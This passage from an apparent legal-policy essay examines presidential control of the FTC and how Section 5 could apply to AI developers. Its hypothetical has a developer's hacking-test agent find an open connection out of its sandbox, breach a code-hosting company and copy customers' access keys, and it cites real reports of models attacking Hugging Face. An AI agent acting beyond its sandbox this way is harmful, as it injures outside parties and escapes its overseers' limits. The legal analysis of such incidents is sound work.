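In July 2026, the FTC's two commissioners, Ferguson and Meador, split 1-1 over the quantum computing company IonQ's plan to buy the chip manufacturer SkyWater Technology for $1.8 billion. Ferguson supported a consent order that the staff had negotiated, because he feared that IonQ could deny SkyWater's services to rivals and see their confidential technical information. Meador thought the evidence of harm was too thin. After the vote, the FTC ended its inquiry, and the deal closed on August 1 without conditions. Mayer Brown lawyers warn in *The FTC's Two-Commissioner Deadlock's Impact On Antitrust Policy*, published on Mondaq, that similar splits could block civil investigative demands, lawsuits and settlements.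 Either commissioner could therefore stall a case against an AI developer by voting no.

The split is weak evidence that the commissioners are independent of Trump, since nothing in Mayer Brown's account suggests that he had taken a side. He could also break a future tie without waiting for the Senate by firing one of the two commissioners. The other would then be a majority of the members in office and, under the rule's wording, could act alone. A company that lost a one-person vote could argue in court that the FTC had no authority to shrink its quorum so far. A one-member commission is plausible. Trump fired the three Democrats on the Consumer Product Safety Commission in May 2025, and by June 2026 that agency had been operating with a single commissioner for ten months, according to Mondaq's *Senate Begins Process To Approve Nominations*.

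### What a minority commissioner could do

Before the firings, the FTC usually had members whom the president's party had not chosen. They lost most contested votes, but because commissioners vote on complaints, settlements, rules and policy statements, they saw the evidence and the staff's advice before the agency acted. Under the agency's rules, any commissioner can also require that a matter up for decision go on a meeting agenda instead of passing by written circulation. A commissioner who disagreed could publish the reasons.

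Ferguson used that freedom himself in January 2025. In the last days of the Biden administration, the Democratic majority released early findings from a study of companies that use personal data to set individual prices. Ferguson dissented, and Holyoak joined him. According to National Law Review's *FTC to Launch New Study on Personalized Pricing*, he argued that the staff had not finished gathering facts, and quoted their own admission that "there is much more work to do". Unlike a trade association making the same complaint, Ferguson had been a member of the commission while the staff did the work.

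Agreement between the parties was also informative. When the FTC began that study in 2024 by sending compulsory orders to eight companies, including Mastercard and McKinsey, the vote was 5-0, and Ferguson and Holyoak each wrote a concurring statement. Commissioners with strong reason to object had reviewed the plan and supported it. On October 28, 2026, Ferguson and Meador voted 2-0 to send new pricing orders to nine companies. That decision may have been just as sound, but the vote gives outsiders less reassurance, as will any 2-0 vote against an AI developer that has quarreled with the White House.

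The remaining commissioners still disagree in public, as they did over IonQ. In *For Single-Party FTC, Easier Suits May Come With A Cost*, Koenig (2026) weighs how fewer dissents help Ferguson against the loss of the "moderating influence" that comes from winning over commissioners from two parties.

The removal of the Democratic commissioners may matter most for cases that the agency drops. Commissioners normally dissent only when there is a vote, and a staff investigation can end without one, so even when the Democrats were in office they could miss a favor to a friendly company. But they could ask the staff why a case had stalled, and they had a political motive to ask. Members of Congress share that motive but don't work inside the agency.

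### Executive Order 14215

Trump signed Executive Order 14215, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025), on February 18, 2025, a month before he fired Slaughter and Bedoya. In it he made "Presidential supervision and control of the entire executive branch" official policy and said that earlier administrations had let independent agencies operate "with minimal Presidential supervision". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) promised "no carve-out" for these agencies, apart from monetary policy. The order does cover the Federal Reserve's supervision of banks. According to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Issues Executive Order Asserting Greater Control Over Independent Agencies* (2025), independent agencies must now align their proposed regulations, legal interpretations, spending and priorities with the White House.

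**Rules.** Under an order that President Clinton signed in 1993, most agencies send significant draft rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the president's executive office, before publishing them. Clinton exempted independent regulatory agencies from this review. Trump's order ended the exemption for nearly all of them, as Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* explains, so the FTC must now submit every significant rule, both as a proposal and in its final form. This is probably the least important part of the order for AI developers, because the FTC oversees them mainly through investigations and lawsuits, which the review doesn't cover.

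The FTC's chair must regularly consult the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the White House offices for domestic and economic policy, and must "coordinate policies and priorities" with them. The agency must also create the post of White House Liaison, to be held by a political appointee, and clear its strategic plan with OMB. OMB sets performance standards for the heads of independent agencies and reports to the president on how well they meet them. Earlier presidents could call a chair they had chosen, but Trump made regular contact a requirement.

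The order refers to priorities, not individual cases, but it does not ban discussing a case. The White House depends on the chair for much of what it learns, which weakens the order as a means of control. The order also requires only the chair to consult, so Meador could vote against a policy that Ferguson had agreed on with the White House.

**Spending.** After Congress appropriates money, OMB releases it in portions, a step called apportionment. The order requires OMB to review whether independent agencies' spending fits the president's policies. OMB may then adjust their portions "by activity, function, project, or object", and may forbid spending on a particular activity if the law permits.

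The order's spending provision could become its most powerful one for AI. To test a developer's claims about its safeguards, the FTC would need engineers, computing power and probably outside experts. OMB could deny it the money for them, and the investigation would stall without any commissioner voting to close it. But OMB can do this only where Congress has left it discretion. The order gives it no authority to override an appropriations law that sets money aside for a particular job. OMB also cannot use extra money to make two commissioners vote for a complaint they think is weak.

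The president's and the attorney general's opinions on questions of law are now "controlling on all employees" of the executive branch. Employees need permission from the president, or written permission from the attorney general, to advance a conflicting view as the position of the United States in a regulation, in guidance or in court. The FTC used to decide for itself how to read its own statutes. Now, if the attorney general concluded that a developer's promise to build "safe" AI is too vague to deceive anyone, FTC lawyers who disagreed would need that permission to argue otherwise in court.

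The order makes no exception for in-house cases, in which the commissioners act as judges. If an accused company argues that the law does not cover its conduct, the attorney general may already have settled the question. Kovacic and Winerman think an agency needs the most independence when it judges a case, but the order gives the commissioners none on questions of law. The commissioners still decide the facts, and a company that loses can appeal to a court, which does not have to follow the attorney general's opinion.

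Trump also included a standard clause in the order that preserves "the authority granted by law" to agencies and their heads. In February 2025, a commissioner could have cited that clause to refuse a White House instruction, and under *Humphrey's Executor* the president could not lawfully have fired the commissioner for refusing. A commissioner can still refuse, but since *Slaughter* the president can fire them for it. The ruling therefore greatly strengthened the order, which was already sixteen months old.

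### Renaming artificial intelligence

A second order extends presidential direction to the wording of the agency's documents. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which replaces "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official usage. According to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the change applies to letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. The executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms, but agencies need not rewrite existing regulations or contracts.

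The new term, "Super Intelligence", covers the same technology as the old one, "AI". Trump borrowed the definition of AI in federal law, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, such as a program that recommends songs. Giella (2026) notes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that AI companies normally use the word for a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition.

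The FTC adopted the new vocabulary within a month. Its pricing orders of October 28 define the term "Super Intelligence" and use it throughout for what most people call AI, according to National Law Review. The orders require companies to search even employees' exchanges with "generative SI platforms such as ChatGPT, Copilot, Grok and Claude" for relevant records. Arnold & Porter's *The FTC Ramps Up Its Pricing-Related Inquiries* (2026) tells clients that the agency wants to know about pricing by "superintelligence algorithms".

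This instruction was easy to follow, so the FTC's compliance is weak evidence of how it would respond to a harder one. But these were compulsory legal demands, in which precise wording matters, and the commission used a term that Trump had picked for its promise of "limitless opportunities". The choice could also complicate advertising cases. If the FTC accuses a company of exaggerating by calling an ordinary chatbot superintelligent, the company can reply that the agency uses the same word for every chatbot. That reply would be awkward for the FTC, though it probably would not defeat a well-prepared case.

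Other agencies have complied less consistently, even though Trump called people who keep using the old term "the enemy". Giella found a State Department page that uses both terms, and an Energy Department announcement in which half of the twelve listed projects still have "AI" in their names. The order has no force outside the executive branch. Governor Gavin Newsom told California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would do the same.

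### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force and named four officials to lead it: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Ferguson; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reproduces the announcement. The Force is to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence," protect Americans' interests and improve their lives. It coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and others, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

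The Force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the technology's risks and opportunities and recommend what role the federal government should play. It will also review how agencies learn about AI-related breaches and other failures. Its members also include the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries and the former AI czar David Sacks, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The Force cannot order the FTC to open or close a case. It has no statutory authority or budget, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), and STL.News (2026) found no enforcement powers in Trump's announcement.

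Ferguson's two jobs conflict because the FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, while the Force is supposed to work with both. On September 29, the two companies signed a White House accord on policing themselves, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk. Stan reports that Ferguson was present. News of the FTC's inquiry came the next day, according to *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026).

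FTC staff might find that a leading developer misled customers about its safeguards, and that the best remedy would keep its newest model off the market for two months. As FTC chairman, Ferguson should ask whether the evidence proves a violation and whether the remedy fits it, but his role as a leader of the Force would also require him to ask how the delay would affect America's lead over China. Section 5 does not exempt companies that are important to national competition, but Ferguson reports to a president who, according to CNN (2026), puts outpacing China and preserving AI's economic gains ahead of public worries about the technology.

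The conflict could also make the FTC too harsh. The White House accord is voluntary, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but declined to sign. When the Force asks a company for its next voluntary commitment, one of the officials asking will be able to demand the company's internal documents in his other job. The company could have that power in mind even if he doesn't mention it.

If the Force's review leads developers to report accidents to the government more promptly, Ferguson could receive a developer's report in one role and use it against that developer in the other. A written rule on who may use such reports, and for what, would largely solve this, but Trump's announcement did not include one.

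A reasonable defense of the arrangement is that without Ferguson, the four leaders would include nobody whose main job is protecting consumers, and a report on the federal role in AI should draw on the agency that already brings cases. He has also shown no special deference to the industry. In September he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for new regulation and an exemption from antitrust law at the same time. He called this his personal opinion and named no company. But Anthropic's chief executive had asked for such an exemption the week before, and by the end of the month the public knew that the FTC was investigating Anthropic. The remark answers the worry that Ferguson is too friendly to developers in general, but it doesn't reassure a developer that fears he has already made up his mind.

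On balance, the defense supports having the FTC represented on the Force, but not by the person who decides whether to pursue the Force's main partners. A senior official with no part in the AI cases could have represented it instead. Ferguson could also recuse himself from those cases, but under the quorum rule Meador would then decide them alone.

### What the president does not control

An executive order cannot give the FTC powers that Congress withheld. In August 2026, the agency acknowledged that it has no authority to ban personalized pricing in all circumstances. Trump also cannot appoint a fourth Republican commissioner or rewrite the legal definition of artificial intelligence, so he asked his science adviser for a draft to propose to Congress.

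The Senate can decline to act on a nomination, and it returned one of Trump's nominees for the Consumer Product Safety Commission without a vote. When Trump nominated Mufarrige to the FTC, *Trump Taps Consumer Protection Chief For FTC Spot* (Perlman, 2026) reported that the timing of his confirmation was unclear. But delay restrains a president only if he needs another vote on the commission. With two commissioners who agree, the agency can do everything it could do with five, and the Senate has no say over firings.

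Congress decides how much money the FTC gets. At the April hearing, Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee that oversees the agency, recalled that an earlier Congress had refused to fund it until it made reforms, after what he called massive overreach in the 1960s and 1970s. Withholding money was effective against an agency that Congress thought was doing too much, but it would work badly against one that spared the president's friends, because a smaller budget would leave even fewer people to investigate them. Congress could instead set aside money for a specific task, such as hiring engineers to examine AI models, which would limit OMB's freedom to redirect it.

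A company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw a compulsory order, and if the company still refuses to answer, only a federal judge can make it comply. The president cannot remove federal judges over their rulings, and they decide for themselves what the FTC Act means. But they can act only on disputes that reach them, so if a developer answers every demand and settles quietly, a judge may never review the agency's conduct.

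## What consumer law lets the FTC require of an AI developer

The FTC would base a case against a frontier developer mainly on Section 5's ban on unfair or deceptive practices.

Larkfield, a frontier developer, is testing how well its next model can hack. It tells an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) to break into a practice target inside a sandbox, a test environment that should have no connection to the internet. But an engineer has left one connection open. The agent finds it, enters the servers of Depot, a company that stores code for other people, and copies the access keys of 40,000 customers. Depot shuts down for two days, and its customers have to replace their keys and search their own systems for intruders. Larkfield closes the connection the next morning. In its published safety policy, Larkfield promises that it tests hacking skills only in environments "isolated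 from the internet".

The story is loosely based on the attack on Hugging Face, an AI development platform. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models were responsible (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). The details about Larkfield and Depot are invented.

### The demand for records

FTC staff would probably start with a civil investigative demand, which can cover physical objects as well as records and testimony, according to the FTC's memo on its powers. In 2023, the FTC sent OpenAI a demand for all public statements about what its products could do, its procedures for assessing risk before a release, and information on every attempt to hijack its models with hidden instructions, as summarized by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The demands that OpenAI and Anthropic received in October 2026 run to more than 50 pages each, according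 to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

The FTC's staff would want Larkfield's agent logs, the sandbox's network settings, the engineers' messages and the drafts of the safety policy. Ferguson has said that "audit trails tell the real story". A chairman's remark cannot create a legal duty to keep records, so *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan's column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, overstates its effect in concluding that it creates a de facto federal standard under which companies need permanent logs of who authorized an agent's task and what limits applied. Still, a developer without logs would struggle to show that it had been careful.

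Larkfield could petition the FTC to limit or quash the demand. The full commission rules on such petitions, so the agency that sent the demand would also decide the challenge to it. If the commissioners refused, Larkfield could repeat its objections, including constitutional ones, when the FTC went to court to enforce the demand. It would risk punishment for contempt only if it then disobeyed the court's order.

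The FTC could also send compulsory orders to Larkfield and its rivals under Section 6(b), which lets it study an industry without suspecting anyone of a violation. A company that ignores such an order can owe a penalty for each day of delay, starting thirty days after it receives a notice. The maximum is $698 a day (eCFR, *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*, 2025), which comes to about $255,000 over a full year. The FTC can also seek a court order, which would worry a frontier developer more than the penalty.

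### Whether Larkfield deceived anyone

Once the staff have the evidence, the commissioners decide whether they have reason to believe Larkfield broke the law. Under the FTC's policy, a company deceives consumers if it makes a claim, leaves something out or does something else that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. The claim or omission must also be material, meaning likely to affect what consumers buy or do.

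Section 5, unlike ordinary fraud, does not require the FTC to prove that Larkfield meant to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money (Jones 2026, *Intuit, Incorporated versus Federal Trade Commission*). This makes consumer law easier to apply to AI agents than hacking law. Zweifel-Keegan reports that law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee about a gap in the main federal hacking statute, which requires a person to "intentionally access" a computer. Larkfield's engineers intended to attack a practice target and had never thought about Depot.

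Larkfield's promise of isolation was specific and false. In comments to the FTC, Sayyed (2026) treats express, falsifiable claims about AI products as a settled basis for a deception case. If Larkfield had promised only to "take security seriously", the FTC would have had little to disprove.

Whether a safety policy counts as a promise to consumers is less clear. The best argument that it does comes from privacy law. Since the late 1990s, the FTC has treated companies' privacy policies as promises and taken action when companies broke them, according to Solove and Hartzog (2016). *Those AI Commitments From the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary*, a law firm's article, applies the same reasoning to AI companies' safety commitments. Zweifel-Keegan also expects that the FTC can enforce the commitments leading developers made at the White House in September 2026.

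But Solove and Hartzog found that nearly all the privacy cases ended in settlements, leaving no meaningful body of court decisions. Larkfield could therefore ask a judge to consider the theory almost afresh. It would have a decent argument, because a safety policy describes how a company handles dangers to everyone, while a privacy policy tells customers what will happen to their own data. Few people choose a chatbot because of the developer's sandbox rules, and many readers of a safety policy are officials and researchers.

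The FTC's case would be much stronger if Larkfield's salespeople had quoted the policy to win over business customers. The FTC told the Senate in 2026 that the consumers it protects include small businesses, and in its 2023 demand it asked OpenAI how it marketed its products to businesses. A clinic that paid for Larkfield's model because of its strict testing could be a misled consumer, even though the model never touched the clinic's data.

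The wording of a commitment can also defeat a case. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) describes the eight commitments that 15 companies eventually made to the Biden administration. The companies said they intended to follow them until regulations covering the same issues took effect, and the first round covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time. A company could sincerely intend to follow a commitment in 2023 and change its mind in 2026, so to prove deception the FTC would have to show that the company never had the intention or that reasonable consumers understood it as a continuing promise.

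A deception case also protects the wrong people here. It protects Larkfield's customers, who may have relied on the policy but weren't hurt by the agent. The agent hurt Depot's customers, who had to replace their keys and had probably never read the policy.

### Why developers might promise less

If the FTC can sue over a broken safety promise but no law requires developers to make one, the easiest way to avoid a lawsuit is to promise nothing. Larkfield's lawyers could replace "we test only in isolated environments" with "we aim to use appropriate isolation", or delete the sentence. A rival that had never published a policy would face no deception claim over the same accident, so the FTC would put the most legal pressure on developers that disclose the most about their safety practices.

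*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds that developers revise their voluntary commitments unilaterally, and that when one weakens its standards, the others have a commercial incentive to follow. Fear of liability would give them another reason to weaken their commitments.

FTC enforcement could discourage developers from checking whether they keep their promises. According to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), it is often unclear whether companies follow their own policies, and outside reviews could help settle this. Anthropic and the AI company G42 have committed to commission such reviews. But the FTC can demand a report that documents a breach, so a cautious lawyer might advise against commissioning a review.

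The history of privacy policies suggests that the effect may be modest. Companies kept publishing them after the FTC began to enforce them, and Solove and Hartzog found that companies used the settlements as guidance. The comparison is imperfect, because other laws require many businesses to publish privacy notices. Safety policies have some outside support too, since they play a key role in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. I would be surprised to see them vanish, but

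 the precise promises in them are easy to soften, and those are the ones that outsiders can check.

Softer wording would not protect Larkfield from a case over claims it had already made, or from a charge of unfairness, which the FTC can bring even if a company has made no promise.

### Whether Larkfield acted unfairly

To show that a practice is unfair under 15 U.S.C. 45(n), the FTC must prove that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. In a case against Larkfield, the practice at issue would be its decision to run a hacking test behind weak barriers.

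**Injury.** Depot's customers spent time and money replacing their keys, and some may lose more if the keys reach criminals. Small losses across 40,000 people can add up to substantial injury. If the agent had only read public pages, as OpenAI said its models did on several government websites, the FTC could show almost no injury. As a commissioner in 2024, Ferguson objected to a case against the maker of an AI writing tool, arguing that other people's possible misuse of it did not prove substantial injury. Larkfield is in a worse position than that company because its own agent did the damage during its own test.

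Depot's losses are harder to fit into the test, because the statute refers to injury to consumers and Depot bought nothing from Larkfield. In its policy statement on unfairness, the FTC contrasts the injured consumer with a merchant injured by a dishonest competitor. Larkfield could cite that contrast to argue that Depot is a merchant and should sue for itself. The FTC would do better to build its case on Depot's customers. They did not buy from Larkfield either, but the statutory test does not require that.

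Avoidability is the easiest element for the FTC to prove. Depot's customers did not know about the test and could not have protected themselves by choosing a different AI company. They could not have avoided the injury even if, as Larkfield might argue, Depot should have had better security.

**Benefits.** Larkfield would argue that developers have to test hacking skills to learn which models are dangerous. The FTC would reply that it objects to the open connection, not the test. If Larkfield could have closed the connection in an afternoon, leaving it open had no benefit worth weighing against the harm. The question would be closer if the test needed some internet access to give realistic results, because the judge would then have to weigh that realism against the risk to outsiders.

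Larkfield may also argue that the agent, not the company, chose to attack Depot. Ferguson rejects this defense. He compares agents to tools, and he suggested in September 2026 that developers should be liable for harm when they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that lead to hacks, according to The News International. The comparison is less convincing when an agent does something its makers did not request or expect. But the FTC could avoid that argument by focusing on the barriers, which people designed. It has long sued companies for failing to take reasonable measures to secure consumers' data, and a case against Larkfield would extend that approach to data held by a third party.

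The model's unreleased status is a weaker defense. Section 5 covers practices "in or affecting commerce", and the attack interrupted a business that sells a service. Larkfield was also testing a product it planned to sell. Even if Depot and all its customers were abroad, the FTC could rely on a 2006 amendment that covers foreign commerce when material conduct occurs in the United States.

On these facts, unfairness is the better charge because it matches the harm people suffered, while the deception charge depends on who read a policy and why. If the accident were less harmful, the FTC might have only the deception charge.

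### Choosing a judge

The FTC could bring its complaint in-house or in federal court, but the in-house route has become risky. In *Intuit*, the agency accused the maker of TurboTax of advertising its software as free when most taxpayers did not qualify for the free version. After a federal judge denied a preliminary injunction, the agency switched to an in-house case. The commissioners upheld their administrative judge's finding against Intuit and imposed a 20-year order, which the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi threw out in March 2026.

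Jones reasoned that a deceptive advertising claim closely resembles the old claims of fraud and deceit, which the Constitution reserves for the courts. The Justice Department (2026) declined to ask the Supreme Court to review the decision, stressing that it covered only deceptive advertising and left the FTC free to sue in federal court. In practice, the decision reaches beyond three states because a company can challenge an in-house FTC order in any circuit where it does business. A developer with customers in Texas could therefore take its case there.

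Cooley's *Fifth Circuit Holds FTC Adjudication of Deceptive Advertising Claims Is Unconstitutional* (2026) notes that the court left open whether a statement in a privacy policy counts as advertising. Larkfield's safety policy raises the same question. Cooley also thinks the FTC may still be able to try unfairness claims in-house, because they have no obvious predecessor in the common law. But Ferguson may not want to, since he said in September 2026 that he was "well and fully done" with in-house trials in conduct cases, according to *FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission*.

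Under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, the FTC can seek an injunction in federal court only when it has reason to believe that a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. In 2019, an appeals court upheld the dismissal of a case against the drug company Shire because the conduct was long past, according to Justia's *Federal Trade Commission v. Shire ViroPharma Inc* (2019). The FTC had warned that companies could escape a lawsuit by stopping as soon as an investigation began. The judges answered that the agency could still pursue past conduct in its own administrative proceedings, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Can’t Challenge Prior Acts in Federal Court Says Third Circuit*.

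That answer is much less reassuring now. Larkfield closed the connection within a day, so it could argue that a judge has nothing left to stop. The FTC would have to show that the same accident was likely to happen again, perhaps because Larkfield still had no procedure for checking its sandboxes, or that the company was still making false claims about them. If the FTC could show neither, it would have to use the in-house process that its chairman wants to abandon.

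### What an order could require

Larkfield would probably settle. A company that settles administratively does not have to admit liability, but it gives up its right to judicial review. The FTC publishes the proposed order for 30 days of comment before deciding whether to make it final.

The order could require Larkfield to check every sandbox before a test, keep logs, report escapes to the FTC and stop making false claims about its safeguards. It could also require an outside expert to assess the safety program regularly, as many FTC privacy settlements have. This would give the agency technical help it may not have on its own staff. But in such settlements the company usually hires and pays the assessor, so the order needs to specify what the assessor must examine and report.

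The FTC has also used settlements to make companies delete AI models. In 2021, for example, the photo app company Everalbum had to delete models it had developed with its users' photos. This remedy makes sense when a company built the model with data it should not have used. Larkfield's model existed before the attack, so the FTC would have good reason to demand that Larkfield delete the stolen keys and anything it had trained on them, but not the whole model. An order to destroy a frontier model over one open connection would be hard to defend in court. But a company can agree to terms that a judge would not impose, and a developer in a hurry to end an investigation might accept many of them.

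After the order takes effect, FTC staff review Larkfield's reports and can ask for more. If the company breaks an administrative order, the government can ask a federal court to penalize it and give it further instructions. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §45*, the commission can also change its own orders after notice and a hearing if the facts or the law change. Later commissioners might therefore relax the terms.

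### Penalties and refunds

Larkfield would ordinarily pay no civil penalty for its first violation of Section 5, because penalties apply mainly when a company breaks an existing order or a specific rule. The maximum is $53,088 per violation. The government made no inflation adjustment for 2026, according to another agency's notice (Federal Register, 2026).

Each day that a company continues to disobey an order counts as a separate violation. If Larkfield signed an order to isolate its tests and then ran them with an open connection for 90 days, the maximum penalty would be 90 × $53,088, or about $4.8 million, which a frontier developer could easily afford. If a court instead counted each of the 40,000 affected customers as a violation, the maximum would be about $2.1 billion, so the parties would fight hard over how to count violations. In either case, a judge can set a much lower penalty.

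The FTC could write a rule on testing AI agents under Section 18 of the FTC Act, and developers would then face penalties for a first violation. Before issuing the rule, the agency would have to show that the practice the rule targets is prevalent and hold hearings with some cross-examination. It can also seek penalties from a company that knowingly does something the agency has already condemned in a litigated in-house case against someone else. If Ferguson gives up in-house trials, the FTC will issue no new decisions of that kind.

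Refunds are harder still to obtain. For decades, the FTC got most of its refunds for fraud victims by suing under Section 13(b). The U.S. Supreme Court ended that practice in *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), when it unanimously reversed a lower court's order that the payday lender Scott Tucker pay $1.27 billion. Section 13(b) mentions only injunctions, which stop future conduct. Justice Stephen Breyer reasoned that Congress would not have put conditions on refunds under Section 19 of the act if the FTC could get the same money under Section 13(b) without meeting them.

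Under Section 19, the FTC must first win an in-house order and then persuade a federal court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The first step is at risk in advertising cases after *Intuit*. The second would be hard against Larkfield, because leaving a connection open by mistake is careless rather than dishonest. So the clinic that paid for strict testing would probably get nothing through the FTC unless Larkfield agreed to pay.

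Some other statutes, such as those on children's privacy and online subscriptions, let the FTC seek money directly in court. Its $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon concerned subscriptions. State attorneys general can often seek refunds and penalties under their states' consumer laws. In April 2026 the FTC told the Senate that *AMG* was correctly decided and asked Congress to restore its power to obtain refunds.

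### Before a model is released

The FTC does not license AI models, so Larkfield could sell a new one without showing it to the agency first. It also cannot set a general limit on how capable a model may be, or prosecute Larkfield's engineers for hacking.

The FTC can come closest to blocking a release by asking a judge for an injunction because the company is about to break the law. If Larkfield planned to advertise the model as unable to attack outside systems, and its own tests had shown the opposite, the FTC could ask the judge to stop the false advertising before launch. An existing consent order could also require the company that signed it, but no other, to get an outside assessment before each release.

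Suppose Larkfield corrected its advertising and secured its sandboxes, but still wanted to release a model that was very good at hacking. To stop the release, the FTC would have to prove that it was likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers could not avoid the injury, and that the model's benefits did not outweigh it. Most of the evidence would come from tests that Larkfield had designed and run itself.

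## What presidential direction changed in the FTC's AI work

The FTC was already pursuing AI companies before Trump returned to office. Under Lina Khan, its previous chair, it demanded records from OpenAI in 2023. The agency had filed no complaint against OpenAI when Khan left in early 2025, and outsiders cannot tell how far the investigation got.

Khan's public AI cases mostly involved less advanced systems and more familiar wrongs. At an FTC meeting, TechFreedom (2024), a think tank often skeptical of regulation, reviewed the year's main cases. The agency had barred the drugstore chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition that the agency considered unfair and biased, and it had cracked down on scams that exploited the AI name. In September 2024, it announced five cases together as Operation AI Comply, aimed at businesses that used "AI hype" or sold AI technology "that can be used in deceptive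 and unfair ways" (FTC, 2024).

One of the five cases was against DoNotPay, which had promoted its chatbot as a robot lawyer. Ferguson, then a minority commissioner, voted for that case but doubted that the public would benefit if regulators defended lawyers' monopoly against a company that advertised such a system honestly. The commissioners authorized four of the cases unanimously, according to Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness*. They split 3-2 along party lines on the fifth, against a small company called Rytr.

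### The case against Rytr

Rytr sold a writing assistant with more than 40 tools, for text such as emails, song lyrics and job descriptions. One tool wrote customer reviews from a product name or a few keywords, and users could generate unlimited reviews for $29 a month. The FTC alleged that the software made up specific details the user had never supplied, so a review posted unedited would almost certainly contain something false. According to the complaint, some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews.

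Rytr had not posted any reviews itself, so Khan's majority relied on a doctrine called "means and instrumentalities", which goes back to a 1922 case about a company that put false wool labels on clothing. The retailers knew the labels were false, so the company argued that it had deceived nobody. The Supreme Court held it responsible because it had given the retailers the means to defraud shoppers. The FTC majority also accused Rytr of unfairness, saying its tool was likely to injure consumers and had little or no legitimate use. Rytr settled and agreed to stop offering any service for writing reviews. The commission made the consent order final on December 16, 2024, with both Republicans dissenting.

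Ferguson had opposed the case against Rytr before he became chairman. In his *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), he accepted that suppliers can be liable if their product has no real use except deception, if they provide false sales material that others repeat, or if they know, or have reason to know, that a customer will use their product to break the law. In his view, the complaint alleged none of these things. He wrote that if a tool were illegal merely because someone might misuse it, the FTC could go after the makers of pencils and printers. He compared Rytr's tool to the Betamax video recorder, which the Supreme Court allowed in 1984 because it had substantial lawful uses, even though people could use it to copy television programs illegally.

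Melissa Holyoak, the other Republican, wrote the dissent on unfairness. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024), she also warned the agency against using settlements to advance claims that a court would probably reject.

The Republicans had the better argument about the complaint as written, since it did not identify a single published review generated by Rytr's tool. Whether Rytr knew of any misuse is a closer question, because a company whose records show one customer generating thousands of reviews has some reason to wonder what that customer is doing with them. The commission could have investigated how the reviews were used before it settled.

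### An instruction to revisit old cases

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, gave the FTC two instructions, which Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* quotes in full. The first was to review every investigation begun under the previous administration to make sure that none relied on legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". The second was to review the agency's final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, and to seek to change or cancel any that had the same effect.

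The FTC released Rytr from its settlement on December 22, 2025, six months before the Supreme Court ruled in *Slaughter*. The plan was not a law, and *Humphrey's Executor* still formally protected commissioners, but they wrote in the *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* that the plan "requires" the review. Inside Privacy called the decision the FTC's first action to implement the plan.

The commissioners adopted nearly every point in the 2024 dissents, including the pencil example. They concluded that Rytr had not violated Section 5, so the consent order protected nobody and placed an undue burden on AI innovation. They therefore cancelled the order because they found it legally defective, not merely to speed up AI development. They also cited the DoNotPay order as an example of the enforcement they meant to continue. Still, they treated the president's AI policy as part of the "public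 interest" they must weigh under the FTC Act, and a future commission could rely on that policy when an order's legal defects are less obvious.

Nobody was in a position to test the FTC's reasoning in court. Rytr consented to the change and had no reason to appeal, and shoppers who might have read fake reviews had not taken part in the case.

Rytr can offer its old tool again, but larger companies may have gained more. A general-purpose chatbot can write a fake review as easily as Rytr's software could, and under Khan's theory its developer might have faced a similar complaint. Shoppers probably lost little, because the FTC kept its 2024 rule against fake reviews and wrote to companies about complying with it. Fox Rothschild (2026) sees a shift from policing the tool to policing the person who publishes the review. Ferguson had argued for much the same approach in a September 2024 speech,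 calling for action when someone uses a deepfake to invent a product endorsement.

The instruction on investigations is more troubling than the one on orders because it called for a review of a fixed set of existing investigations, each with a particular target. Kovacic and Winerman would keep such work at some distance from politicians. The White House named no company, but the 2023 inquiry into OpenAI fell within the instruction's terms, and the public would have no way to know if the staff dropped it because of the plan. The review covered only cases begun under the previous administration, which left Ferguson free to use equally broad theories in new ones.

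### The statement on state AI laws

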